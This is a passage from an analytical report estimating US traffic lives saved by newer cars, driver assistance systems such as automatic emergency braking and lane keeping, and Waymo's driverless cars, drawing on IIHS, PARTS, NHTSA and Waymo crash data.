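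Some adjustments go too far, however, and remove part of the benefit of a newer car. NHTSA's 2013 study held rollover, ejection and airbag deployment fixed, and the 2020 study held rollover fixed. Stability control prevents rollovers, so comparing only crashes with the same rollover outcome leaves out one of its main benefits. Adjusting for belt use likewise removes the benefit of belt reminders, which get more people to buckle up.

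None of these studies measured the speed at impact, which matters more than whether a police officer recorded speeding. None adjusted for income, the driver's past record or the distance to a hospital. At most, they grouped vehicles by type, so the weight of the vehicle and of whatever it hit could still affect the results. Zhang and colleagues also did not adjust for alcohol, speeding or the type of road, so part of their 1.31 may still reflect the driver.

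### Death rates by model

IIHS's *Driver death rates remain high for small cars, models with powerful engines* (2026) compares models of about the same age, so it cannot measure the effect of a car's age, but its figures show how much the driver matters. It covers 2023 models and earlier versions with the same design, going back to 2020. From 2021 to 2024, an average of 37 drivers died per million registered vehicle years (a vehicle year is one vehicle registered for one year). The Kia Rio had the highest rate, 170, and six models had no driver deaths.

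The institute adjusts for the age and sex of drivers with a formula in IIHS's *Procedure for calculating driver death rates by vehicle make and series* (2026):

**Adjusted rate = raw rate × (1 + 1.48*P*) ÷ 1.30**

Here *P* is the share of women aged 25 to 64 among the drivers who died in that model. These women are a low-risk group, so the formula raises the rate for a model they favor. It multiplies the raw rate by 1.34 if they make up half of the deaths, and by 0.77 if they make up none. It doesn't adjust for speed or annual mileage.

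Those omissions matter, as differences between versions of the same model show. The Dodge Charger had a driver death rate of 90, but the version with the powerful HEMI engine had 127. Crashes with the two-wheel-drive Volkswagen Atlas killed 94 drivers of other vehicles per million registered vehicle years, while crashes with the four-wheel-drive version killed 13. The more likely reasons for this sevenfold difference, which the drivetrain can't explain, are who drives each version, where they drive it and chance, since the number of deaths for a single model is small.

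Design improvements are also hard to see in these rates across earlier editions. According to IIHS's *Driver death rates by make and model*, the average was 48 for 2008 models, 28 for 2011 models, 30 for 2014 models and 36 for 2017 models. The 2011 figure covers crashes from 2009 to 2012, when traffic deaths were unusually low nationwide. A 2023 car almost certainly protects its driver better than a 2011 car in the same crash, even though the average death rate is higher for 2023 models.

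### Heavier and taller vehicles

A heavier vehicle protects its own occupants in a collision partly by putting the people in the other vehicle at greater risk. The two vehicles exert equal forces on each other, so the lighter one's speed changes more. If a 6,000-pound pickup hits a 3,000-pound car head-on, the car's speed changes twice as much as the pickup's.

IIHS now publishes deaths on both sides, per million registered vehicle years:

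| Vehicle class | Its own drivers | Drivers of other vehicles | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small cars | 79 | 56 | 135 |
| Midsize cars | 67 | 65 | 132 |
| Small SUVs | 38 | 46 | 84 |
| Midsize SUVs | 24 | 46 | 70 |
| Large SUVs | 26 | 67 | 93 |
| Very large SUVs | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| Large pickups | 29 | 67 | 96 |
| Very large pickups | 24 | 110 | 134 |
| All classes | 37 | 53 | 90 |

Vehicles larger than about a midsize SUV are no safer for their own drivers. Very large pickups have the same driver death rate as midsize SUVs, but their crashes kill 64 more drivers of other vehicles per million each year. Driver behavior also affects these figures. Large cars have an other-driver death rate of 107, almost as high as that of the heaviest pickups, and two versions of the Dodge Charger are near the top of the list.

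The average for other drivers (53) is higher than for the vehicle's own drivers (37), even though the 37 includes single-vehicle crashes. IIHS thinks this is most likely because many of the other vehicles were older and protected their occupants less.

The danger a vehicle poses to pedestrians depends on the height and shape of its front as well as its weight. A low hood tends to hit the legs and tip the person onto the car, while a tall one strikes the torso or head and knocks the person down. IIHS researchers reported in 2023 that vehicles with hoods more than 40 inches high were about 45% more likely to kill a pedestrian they struck than vehicles with sloping hoods 30 inches high or less.

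Between 2009 and 2024, deaths among light-vehicle occupants fell slightly, from 23,447 to 22,713, according to IIHS. Deaths among everyone else, including motorcyclists and truck occupants, rose from 10,436 to 16,541. Taller vehicles are only one possible reason for that rise. Protection for people inside light vehicles has done little for those outside them.

### If every car over 15 protected its occupants like a new one

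Light-vehicle crashes killed 20,490 occupants in 2025. In the data from Zhang and colleagues, 10,442 of the 33,331 drivers who died, or 31%, were in vehicles over 15 years old. Applying that share to all occupants gives about 6,400 deaths a year in such vehicles.

If the risk in an old car is *R* times the risk in a new one, equal protection would prevent a fraction 1 − 1/*R* of those deaths:

- **Raw ratio (1.88):** 6,400 × (1 − 1/1.88) = about 3,000 deaths avoided a year, or 8% of all traffic deaths.
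- **Adjusted ratio (1.31):** 6,400 × (1 − 1/1.31) = about 1,500 deaths avoided a year, or 4%.

The adjusted figure is the better estimate of what replacement would achieve, because the same people would be driving the new cars. Its confidence interval gives a range of 1,400 to 1,600, but the choice of study changes the estimate more. The ratio of 1.41 from NHTSA's 2020 study gives about 1,900.

The 31% comes from two age groups of drivers between 2016 and 2021, and the fleet has aged since then. If the share is now 35%, the adjusted estimate rises to 1,700. Fewer crashes would raise it further. If new cars also had a sixth fewer crashes, as NHTSA estimated for 2008 models compared with 2000 models, the total would be about 2,600. (Emergency braking and lane systems could add to that.)

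Two things lower the estimate. Today's old cars are safer than those in the study, where the newest cars over 15 years old were 2005 models. In 2025 they could be 2009 models, more of which have stability control and side airbags. The replacements might also have taller hoods, which would kill more pedestrians. Vehicles over 15 years old would account for 22% of the 4,978 pedestrians killed by light vehicles in a year if their share of deaths matched their share of miles in the turnover model. If replacing them raised the share with tall hoods by 20 percentage points, about 100 more pedestrians would die each year (4,978 × 0.22 × 0.20 × 0.45).

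In the turnover model, 35% of the fleet, or about 100 million vehicles, is more than 15 years old. That is probably a little high, since the model has 22% of vehicles older than 20 years, while Vasilash's *Vehicles Keep Rolling Along* reports Experian data that put 18.5% outside the latest 20 model years. If replacing 95 million old cars would prevent 1,500 deaths a year, the country would have to replace about 63,000 of them to prevent one death a year.

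## Lives saved by driver assistance

Newer cars also prevent some crashes, because most of them now brake for obstacles and steer back into their lane. If every light vehicle had these systems, about 1,500 fewer people would die each year than in 2025, a drop of only 4%. Automatic emergency braking cuts rear-end crashes by half, but those crashes kill few people, and the systems aimed at deadlier crashes work much less well.

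### How the systems work

Automatic emergency braking uses a camera, a radar or both to track the vehicle ahead. Dividing the distance to that vehicle by the closing speed gives the time left before a collision. A car traveling at 45 mph is 1.5 seconds from hitting a stopped car 30 meters ahead. The system warns the driver first and brakes if the driver doesn't react. Braking helps even when it comes too late to avoid the crash. If the car brakes hard over the last 10 meters, it hits at about 35 mph instead of 45, with 39% less kinetic energy.

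Pedestrian braking uses the same sensors and brakes, but people are harder to avoid than cars because they are smaller, may step out from the side, and are often hard to see at night.

Lane systems use a camera to find the painted lines, and they address cars that drift off the road or into another lane. Lane departure warning only alerts the driver, lane keeping nudges the car back as it reaches a line, and lane centering steers continuously. Lane keeping still fails fairly often. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues, 2025) sorts these failures into perception errors, where the software may misread the lines; planning errors, where it may choose a bad path; and control errors, where it may steer badly along a good one.

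Blind-spot warning detects vehicles beside and just behind the car, and usually turns on a light in the side mirror. It is meant to prevent crashes in which a driver changes lanes into a vehicle they didn't see, but the driver still has to notice the light and stay in their lane.

### Few people die in rear-end crashes

Rear-end crashes are about a third of all crashes but about 7% of fatal ones. Halving deaths in these crashes would prevent about 1,300 deaths a year (36,640 × 0.07 × 0.5), or 3.5% of all crash deaths.

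Wiacek, a researcher at NHTSA, counted lane-departure crashes among light vehicles from 2011 to 2015. Of every 1,000 crashes in which a vehicle drifted into oncoming traffic, 31 were fatal, compared with 13 for vehicles that ran off the edge of the road and fewer than 2 for those that drifted into a vehicle going the same way. Blind-spot warning can save few lives because the collisions it helps prevent, between vehicles moving in the same direction at similar speeds, are rarely severe.

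Single-vehicle road departures caused 34% of crash deaths in 2019, according to *Categorizing Road Departure Residual Crashes for a Simulated Lane-Keep-Assist (LKA) System*. Lane keeping can't address all of these crashes, because in some the driver had already lost control of the car or had swerved to avoid something.

### How PARTS measures effectiveness

The largest studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. For the PARTS report *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), nine carmakers listed the equipment on 98 million vehicles. MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the partnership, matched those vehicles to police crash reports from 16 states and found 7.7 million that had crashed.

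Police reports don't record how far a car travels each year, so PARTS estimates this from crashes that the system can't prevent. Automatic braking can stop a car from hitting the one ahead, but it has little effect on whether another driver hits the car from behind. The number of those hits from behind therefore indicates how much equipped cars are on the road:

**Effectiveness = 1 − (*A* ÷ *B* with the system) ÷ (*A* ÷ *B* without it)**

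Here *A* is the number of crashes in which the car hit the one ahead, and *B* is the number in which another vehicle hit it from behind. Suppose *B* is 1,000 both for cars with the system and for cars without it, while *A* is 510 with the system and 1,000 without it. The effectiveness is then 1 − 0.51 = 49%. PARTS also adjusts for the driver's age and sex, alcohol, weather, speed limit, model year and other factors.

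PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) used mileage that carmakers supplied for 8.6 million vehicles. It found that, per mile driven, other drivers hit cars with automatic braking from behind no more often than cars without it, and possibly less often. If sudden braking caused more of these crashes, *B* would be higher for equipped cars and the system would look better than it is. The estimated reduction in rear-end crashes was 50% using the mileage data and 48% using the usual method.

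PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) breaks the results down by severity:

| System | Crashes it addresses | Reduction in all crashes | Moderate injury or worse | Serious injury or death (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | Hitting the vehicle ahead | 49% | 55% | 42% (36 to 47) |
| Pedestrian braking | Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist with the front | 8.5%* | 8% | 10% (1.5 to 18) |
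| Lane warning only | Running off the road alone | 2%† | 5%† | Not significant |
| Lane warning and keeping | Running off the road alone | 5% | 9% | Not significant |
| Lane warning, keeping and centering | Running off the road alone | 4% | 11% | 12% (0.9 to 21) |

*\*Crashes with at least a possible injury. †Not statistically significant.*

Each reduction applies only to the type of crash that the system is designed to prevent. The last column is the most useful for estimating lives saved, but it includes far more serious injuries than deaths. PARTS tried to analyze fatal crashes separately but had too few for a stable result.

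### Automatic braking

Automatic braking prevents a larger share of moderate injuries than of crashes overall, partly because it turns some injury crashes into minor ones. It is less effective against the worst crashes. PARTS suggests that many of these involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which the systems aren't designed to handle.

Automatic braking's effectiveness against all rear-end crashes rose from 46% in 2015–2017 models to 52% in 2021–2023 models. Its effectiveness against fatal and serious crashes rose from 36% to 44%, although that increase could be due to chance. Effectiveness is lower in heavier vehicles, falling by about 4 percentage points for every extra 1,000 pounds.

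PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) finds that cars with automatic braking make up an unusually large share of crashes into the vehicle ahead among older drivers, on curves, and on snow and ice. Curves can take the vehicle ahead out of a sensor's view, and slippery roads lengthen the stopping distance.

The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute, or UMTRI (2026), reported that automatic braking led to 57% fewer injury crashes in which a General Motors (GM) vehicle hit the one ahead. According to GM, the study matched about 12 million vehicles from model years 2020 to 2024 to more than 700,000 crashes in 18 states. GM is a partner in the research, but the result is very close to the PARTS figure of 55% for moderate or worse injuries. In earlier GM vehicles, automatic braking cut rear-end crashes by 40 to 45%, while a warning alone cut them by 20%.

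### Pedestrian braking

The evidence on pedestrian braking is much less consistent. UMTRI found that it cut injury crashes with pedestrians by 35% in GM vehicles, about four times the PARTS estimate. GM's vehicles were newer, and PARTS combined many designs, including early ones that may have worked poorly. PARTS got higher estimates for 2020 to 2023 models, but its samples were too small to confirm an improvement.

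Darkness complicates estimates of lives saved because about three-quarters of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. In 2022 Jessica Cicchino of IIHS found that automatic braking for pedestrians cut pedestrian crashes by about 27% overall, but she found no evidence that it worked on unlit roads at night, where the speed limit was 50 mph or higher, or while the car was turning. PARTS detected no difference by lighting and no clear difference from automatic high beams, but it had far fewer pedestrian crashes than rear-end crashes to study, so it might have missed a difference.

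A system that prevents a third of pedestrian crashes may therefore prevent a much smaller share of pedestrian deaths. The PARTS figure of 10% for serious and fatal crashes is the more cautious one to use, though newer systems probably do better.

### Lane keeping and blind-spot warning

At least one estimate of lane keeping's effect covers only fatal crashes. *Estimating Effectiveness of Lane Keeping Assist Systems in Fatal Road Departure Crashes* (Scharber, 2024) used NHTSA's records of fatal crashes from 2016 to 2022 and found that models with lane keeping were 24% less likely to run off the road in a fatal single-vehicle crash. The 95% interval is 2% to 42%, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

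Scharber compared vehicle models, and those with lane keeping usually also have automatic braking and blind-spot warning, which she notes may account for some of the 24%. Lane keeping switches off at low speeds, on average below 36 mph in 2023 models. This matters little for deaths, because about three-quarters of the fatal road departures she counted in 2022 happened where the speed limit was at least 40 mph.

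Other studies have found reductions of 8 to 15% in road departures of all severities. The first PARTS study, from 2022, found that lane keeping prevented 8% of all head-on crashes but no measurable share of the fatal and serious ones. A crash report often doesn't show which of the two vehicles left its lane, so researchers can't easily tell whether lane keeping could have helped.

Blind-spot warning cut lane-change crashes by 13% in UMTRI's study. In a Consumer Reports survey, 82% of owners were satisfied with it and 60% said it had helped them avoid a crash, though many of that 60% would probably have noticed the other vehicle in time without the warning.

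### Drivers who switch systems off

Most drivers leave automatic braking on because it does nothing noticeable in normal driving, according to Edmunds' *IIHS finds automation does little to make your car safer*. Lane keeping acts far more often, and some versions pull firmly at the wheel. A 2016 dealership survey found automatic braking on in 93% of cars but lane systems on in only 51%.

The PARTS and Scharber estimates already account for drivers who switch the system off, because they compare cars that have a system with cars that don't, whether or not the driver uses it. Reducing the estimates again for those drivers would count the same loss twice. The estimates also imply that lane keeping prevents a larger share of crashes when it is on. If a system is on in 51% of the cars that have it, and all cars with the system average 12% fewer serious road departures, it prevents about 24% of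 them when in use (0.12 ÷ 0.51). Carmakers might therefore save more lives with a gentler system than with one that catches more drifts but annoys people into turning it off.

### Partial automation

Partial automation (Level 2) combines lane centering with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. The driver must still watch the road. Partial automation should help prevent crashes, because drivers using adaptive cruise control leave larger gaps and change lanes less, according to Automotive Fleet, and lane centering should keep the car from starting to drift.

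Insurance claims show little sign that partial automation adds to the benefit of other driver assistance. In a Highway Loss Data Institute study of model year 2017 to 2019 Nissan Rogues, those with forward collision warning and automatic braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles, and those that also had Nissan's partial automation did no better. According to eDriving, BMWs with automatic braking alone had 13% fewer such claims and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer, but adding BMW's partial automation made no significant difference.

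But insurance claims are a weak test. AutoInformed points out that they don't show whether the system was on or what kind of road the car was on. Partial automation is mainly for highways, and the many claims for low-speed bumps could hide a benefit there. IIHS therefore looked at police-reported crashes per mile on limited-access highways in *Convenience or safety system?* (2024), using the same Nissans and BMWs from model years 2013 to 2017.

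BMWs with partial automation crashed about as often as those with only lane departure prevention. Nissans with partial automation crashed less on highways, but they also crashed less on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or below, where drivers would rarely use it, so the difference is probably explained by the drivers who bought the system or something else about their cars. IIHS's president, David Harkey, described partial automation in IIHS (2024) as "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats".

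Those cars are now at least seven years old, and newer systems may do better. The best evidence for that is the PARTS result from November 2025, in which only cars with lane centering had significantly fewer fatal and serious road departures. But compared with lane keeping alone, lane centering had a slightly smaller reduction in all crashes (4.4% against 5.3%) and a slightly larger reduction in moderate or worse injuries (10.6% against 9.2%), and both differences are well within the margin of error. Tesla has published much lower crash rates for cars with its partial automation switched on, but drivers choose when to use it, so those miles may be easier than the rest.

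Partial automation could also make drivers less attentive. In 2024, IIHS began rating the safeguards against this, such as cameras that check whether the driver is watching the road. Its *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reports that most systems have some safeguards, but that they aren't robust enough. Without better evidence, it is best to assume that partial automation saves no lives beyond those that braking and lane keeping already save.

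### The federal braking rule

NHTSA issued a rule in May 2024 that requires automatic braking, including pedestrian braking, on all new light vehicles. It demands much more than the voluntary pledge that put basic systems on nearly every new car:

- **Vehicles ahead:** In tests, the car must avoid any contact at up to 50 mph without help from the driver, and at up to 62 mph if the driver brakes too gently. It must also brake for an imminent collision at any speed between 6.2 and 90 mph.
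- **Pedestrians:** The car must detect people in daylight and in darkness, and brake for them at speeds up to 45 mph.
- **Off switches:** Carmakers may not install a control whose only purpose is to turn the system off, except on police vehicles.

NHTSA estimates that the rule will save 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year. Of the people saved, 238 would be pedestrians and 124 would be people in rear-end crashes. The numbers are low because NHTSA counts only the gain over the systems carmakers would install anyway.

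The agency estimates the cost at $354 million a year in 2020 dollars. That is about $22 for each new vehicle and $980,000 for each death avoided ($354 million ÷ 362), giving no value to the prevented injuries. The cost is low because the agency assumes that most cars already have the sensors and need only better software. If the true cost were $200 a vehicle, each death avoided would cost $8.8 million.

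Carmakers dispute that assumption. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, argued that avoiding all contact at up to 62 mph is practically impossible with available technology. A car braking at 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity needs about 49 meters to stop from 62 mph, four times as far as from 31 mph, so the system has to predict a crash much earlier. The group warned that cars would brake sooner than other drivers expect, causing new rear-end crashes. The mileage data from PARTS show no such problem with existing systems, but those systems don't have to meet the 62 mph test.

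In November 2024, NHTSA clarified the requirements for warning signals and corrected an error in one pedestrian test, but it refused the carmakers' other requests. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation then asked the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the rule. In January 2025, NHTSA delayed when the November changes would take effect.

The September 2029 deadline was still in place in April 2026, but carmakers couldn't rely on it. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, wrote that the lawsuit and a regulatory freeze by the Trump administration had left it unclear whether the rule would take effect, when, and in what form. At first, a delay would lead to fewer deaths than the headline figure of 362 suggests, because only new cars have to comply. New cars drive perhaps 7% of light-vehicle miles in a rule's first year, so a one-year delay would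 lead to about 25 more deaths in that year (362 × 0.07). The extra deaths would continue for as long as the cars built in that year stayed on the road.

### Deaths avoided at full adoption

The number of lives that all these systems could save depends on how many people die in each kind of crash they address. For 2025, a rough count is:

- **Rear-end crashes:** About 2,050 deaths. This is 7% of 36,640, reduced by a fifth on the assumption that a heavy truck or motorcycle was the striking vehicle in the rest.
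- **Pedestrians and cyclists:** About 5,600 deaths. This takes the 7,677 people killed and assumes that light vehicles struck 81% of them, nine-tenths of those with the front.
- **Road departures:** About 6,300 deaths. Scharber counted 7,279 in 2022, and total traffic deaths have since fallen by about 14%.
- **Lane changes:** About 300 deaths, an assumed figure based on how rarely same-direction crashes are fatal.

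These systems had already reduced the 2025 death toll somewhat. Roughly 37% of the fleet had automatic braking that year, and those cars drove about half of all light-vehicle miles. The other systems probably covered about 40% of miles.

For rear-end crashes, there would have been 2,050 ÷ (1 − 0.5 × 0.418) = 2,592 deaths if no car had automatic braking. If every car had it, there would be 2,592 × (1 − 0.418) = 1,508. Going from the 2025 level to full adoption would therefore avoid 542 deaths a year. The same steps give the other rows:

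| Kind of crash | Deaths in 2025 | Effectiveness | Share of miles already covered | Further deaths avoided a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 2,050 | 42% | 50% | 540 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 5,600 | 10% | 40% | 350 |
| Road departure | 6,300 | 15% | 40% | 600 |
| Lane change | 300 | 13% | 40% | 25 |
| **Total** | **14,250** | | | **About 1,500** |

The 15% for road departures combines the PARTS estimate of 12% with Scharber's 24%, giving more weight to PARTS because its margin of error is smaller.

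Each death appears in only one row, so the rows can be added without counting anyone twice, but adding up the individual systems would count some deaths more than once. Lane warning, keeping and centering all address drifting off the road, so the table uses a single figure for the whole package. When two independent systems address the same crashes, the second can prevent only those the first missed. If one prevents 13% and the other 5%, together they prevent 1 − (0.87 × 0.95) = 17.4%, slightly less than the sum of 18%. Some overlap may remain, because part of the benefit credited to lane keeping could come from other equipment on the same cars.

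Full adoption of these systems would prevent about 2,700 deaths a year, or 7%, compared with a fleet that had none of them. Systems already on the road prevent about 1,200 of those deaths.

Allowing only for sampling error, the further saving is between 1,000 and 2,000 lives. The effectiveness of pedestrian braking could change the estimate more. GM's system prevents 35% of injury crashes. If future systems prevented the same share of pedestrian and cyclist deaths, the saving in that row would rise from 350 to about 1,800 lives, and the total to about 3,000. Making pedestrian braking work on dark roads would probably save more lives than putting today's systems on every car.

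### The AAA Foundation's projection

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, the motoring club's research arm, gives a much larger estimate. It projects that driver assistance could prevent 37 million crashes, 14 million injuries and nearly 250,000 deaths from 2021 through 2050. That averages about 8,300 lives saved a year, or 22% of the deaths that would otherwise occur.

Naumann, Kreuger and colleagues (2023) made the projection in *Examining Safety Benefits of Partial Vehicle Automation Technologies In Uncertain Future* by simulating how the technology spreads, drawing on similar models of automated vehicles in Europe. Their baseline was crashes from 2017 to 2019, according to Autoblog's *AAA study finds ADAS could save more than 8000 lives per year* (2023). They included adaptive cruise control and other driving assistance as well as warnings and braking, and assumed that the systems would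 keep improving.

Adoption assumptions can't explain most of the gap between 8,300 and 2,700 lives saved a year. If the share of miles driven with these systems rises in a straight line from 25% in 2021 to 95% in 2050, which is about as fast as fleet turnover allows, it averages 60% over the 30 years. To prevent 22% of all deaths, the systems would then have to prevent 37% of deaths where present (0.22 ÷ 0.60), about five times the 7% that current field studies support. The four kinds of crash in the table account for only 39% of deaths, so the systems would have to prevent nearly all of those deaths or prevent deaths in other kinds of crash too.

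An earlier AAA Foundation study also suggests that the projection is too high. In *Potential Reduction in Crashes, Injuries and Deaths from Large-Scale Deployment*, Benson, Tefft and colleagues (2018) estimated the most deaths that driver assistance could prevent if every vehicle had it. They left out crashes that the systems probably couldn't have prevented, such as some in which the driver was too drunk to respond to a warning. The remaining crashes killed nearly 9,500 people a year. The later projection has driver assistance saving almost that many lives a year on average, over a period that includes the 2020s, when much of the fleet still lacks it.

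Naumann and colleagues may be right that the systems will improve a great deal by 2050, and 250,000 is a reasonable guess at how many lives much better technology could save. Even if every car had today's systems from the start, they would save about 81,000 lives over 30 years (2,700 × 30), about a third of that figure.

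## Lives saved per mile by driverless cars

On city streets, Waymo's robotaxis have had about 80% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, a much larger reduction than any driver assistance system has achieved. They haven't driven enough miles for anyone to measure their effect on deaths, so estimates of lives saved have to rely on less serious crashes. A driverless car probably reduces deaths per mile by about 70%, but anything from 35% to 85% is plausible.

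### The IIHS study

Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, publishes its driverless mileage, unlike its American competitors. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for IIHS, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in four urban areas from 2021 to 2024.

Raw crash counts for driverless cars and human drivers aren't comparable. Until June 2025, NHTSA required companies to report any physical contact, however slight, but human drivers report only about half of their crashes to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The three researchers read the description of each driverless crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company name on the car. At least two of them had to agree for a crash to count. A crash that set off an airbag always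 counted, but one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene usually didn't.

The researchers began with 1,692 reports from all companies. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and removing those that weren't crashes, weren't on public roads or didn't involve the automation left 736. They judged 159 of these (22%) to be reportable or possibly reportable. Sixty-four of those involved Waymo cars with no human driver inside.

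Those cars had 64 crashes in 49.96 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower (0.28 against 1.49).

This result depends heavily on which incidents the researchers judged reportable. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 of the 736 incidents, and counting all 372 would give Waymo a rate of 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate. But for Waymo to match human drivers, 203 of the 372 would have to be reportable, three times as many as the researchers counted. An error that large is unlikely, because across all companies the police had some involvement in only 16% of the incidents judged not reportable, compared with 68% of those judged clearly reportable.

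| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin figure comes from only two crashes, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 13 per million miles. This makes the figure almost useless for judging how well the cars drove there.

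San Francisco is a more serious exception, but the comparison there is probably unfair to Waymo. Waymo's cars stayed mostly within the city, while the rate for human drivers covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. Crashes are usually more frequent per mile on dense city streets.

### Waymo's own figures

On September 24, 2026, Waymo published results for 271 million driverless miles through the end of June, in the same four areas and Atlanta. The counts below come from the company's data page, some of them worked out from its percentages:

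| Crashes in which | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone was injured | 1,023 | 182 | 82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| A pedestrian was injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| A cyclist was injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| A motorcyclist was injured | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Anyone was seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% |

In Austin, where Waymo had now driven 21 million miles, injury crashes were 84% below the human rate.

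The 82% reduction in injury crashes is almost the same as the 81% that Teoh and colleagues found, but the crash rates behind it are about two and a half times as high for both Waymo and human drivers. Waymo counts every crash involving its cars in which anyone reported an injury, even if nobody would have called the police. For human drivers, it starts with police figures, adds the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most.

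The first adjustment amounts to dividing the police-reported rate by 0.68. Doing the same to the human injury rates in the IIHS study shows how much the second adjustment matters:

| Area | Human injury crashes per million miles in the IIHS study | Divided by 0.68 | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
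| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, unreported crashes explain the whole difference. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still more than three times as high, and the city accounts for over half of the injury crashes expected of human drivers. If San Francisco's benchmark were 1.87, the expected total would fall from 1,023 to about 625, and Waymo's overall reduction would be 71% instead of 82%. The right benchmark is probably closer to Waymo's, since it covers the streets where the cars drive, but 71% is a useful lower figure.

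The 95% reduction in serious crashes is less certain because it rests on three crashes, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. Even if the benchmark is exactly right, chance alone gives a range of 85% to 99% for the reduction. Waymo also counts a crash as serious only if it can get a police report in time to confirm it. Five more confirmed cases would lower the reduction to 86%.

Later releases are likely to include more cases. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces the federal report of a Los Angeles crash in September 2026, in which an SUV crossed three lanes against the traffic and hit a Waymo head-on. The SUV's driver went to the hospital with alleged serious injuries. The Machine Record also reports that in Atlanta in October, a speeding car hit an SUV and then a Waymo that had stopped to avoid it. Two of the speeding car's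 passengers alleged serious injuries.

### Why the mileage is too small to measure deaths

At the rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026, Waymo's 271 million miles would result in about 2.8 deaths. A count that small varies a lot by chance. Even if the cars were as dangerous as average drivers, there would be a 6% chance of no deaths (e^−2.8).

In 2016 the research institute RAND worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were safer than people. The chance of no deaths in *n* miles at a death rate of *r* per mile is e^(−*rn*). For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%, which means that *rn* must be at least 3.0. RAND used the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

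***n* = 3.0 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) = 275 million miles**

At the 2026 rate, the distance is 294 million miles. Measuring the death rate with a 20% margin of error takes far more driving, because it requires about 96 deaths ((1.96 ÷ 0.2)²), or 8.8 billion miles at the 2013 rate. Safer cars would have to drive even farther, because they would be involved in fewer deaths per mile.

City death totals also can't show whether driverless cars save lives. Streetsblog NYC (2026) reports that crash deaths in San Francisco went from 26 in 2023 to 27 in 2025, and that pedestrian deaths in Phoenix rose from 80 in 2019 to 109 in 2023. But Waymo drove only 0.03% of the Phoenix area's surface-street miles in 2023, so even if its cars had prevented every pedestrian death on those miles, they would have prevented about 0.03 of a death that year.

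### Fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars

Waymo's miles have not been free of deaths. At least three fatal crashes have involved its driverless cars:

- **San Francisco, January 2025.** Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents, describes this as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car with nobody inside.
- **Tempe, Arizona, September 2025.** An empty Waymo was slowing to turn right and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist hit it from behind and fell into the next lane. Another car ran over the motorcyclist and drove away, according to Boing Boing (2025). The federal report, which Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces, describes the same sequence.
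- **Dallas, August 2026.** Another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of an empty Waymo, as Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reports.

The San Francisco and Tempe crashes, with their two deaths, happened within the 271 million miles. The right comparison is with how often human-driven vehicles are involved in fatal crashes, not with the expected 2.8 deaths. When two cars collide and one person dies, the national rate counts one death for the miles of both cars, but each car has been in a fatal crash. In the IIHS study, vehicles were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, there would be about six involvements in 271 million miles.

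Two deaths instead of the expected six is a reduction of 67%. The 95% interval runs from 96% fewer to 21% more, so this doesn't prove that the cars prevent deaths. Traffic deaths have declined since 2021–2024, so the expected number is now nearer five, which would make the reduction about 60%. If Waymo's true death rate is 80% below the human rate, about 500 million miles should be enough to show that it is lower. Waymo drives about 17 million miles a month, so it could reach that distance in the second half of 2027.

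In the Tempe and Dallas crashes, having a human driver instead of the Waymo's software would probably not have saved anyone. As long as most cars have human drivers, driverless cars will still be involved in crashes that other people start.

### From injuries to deaths

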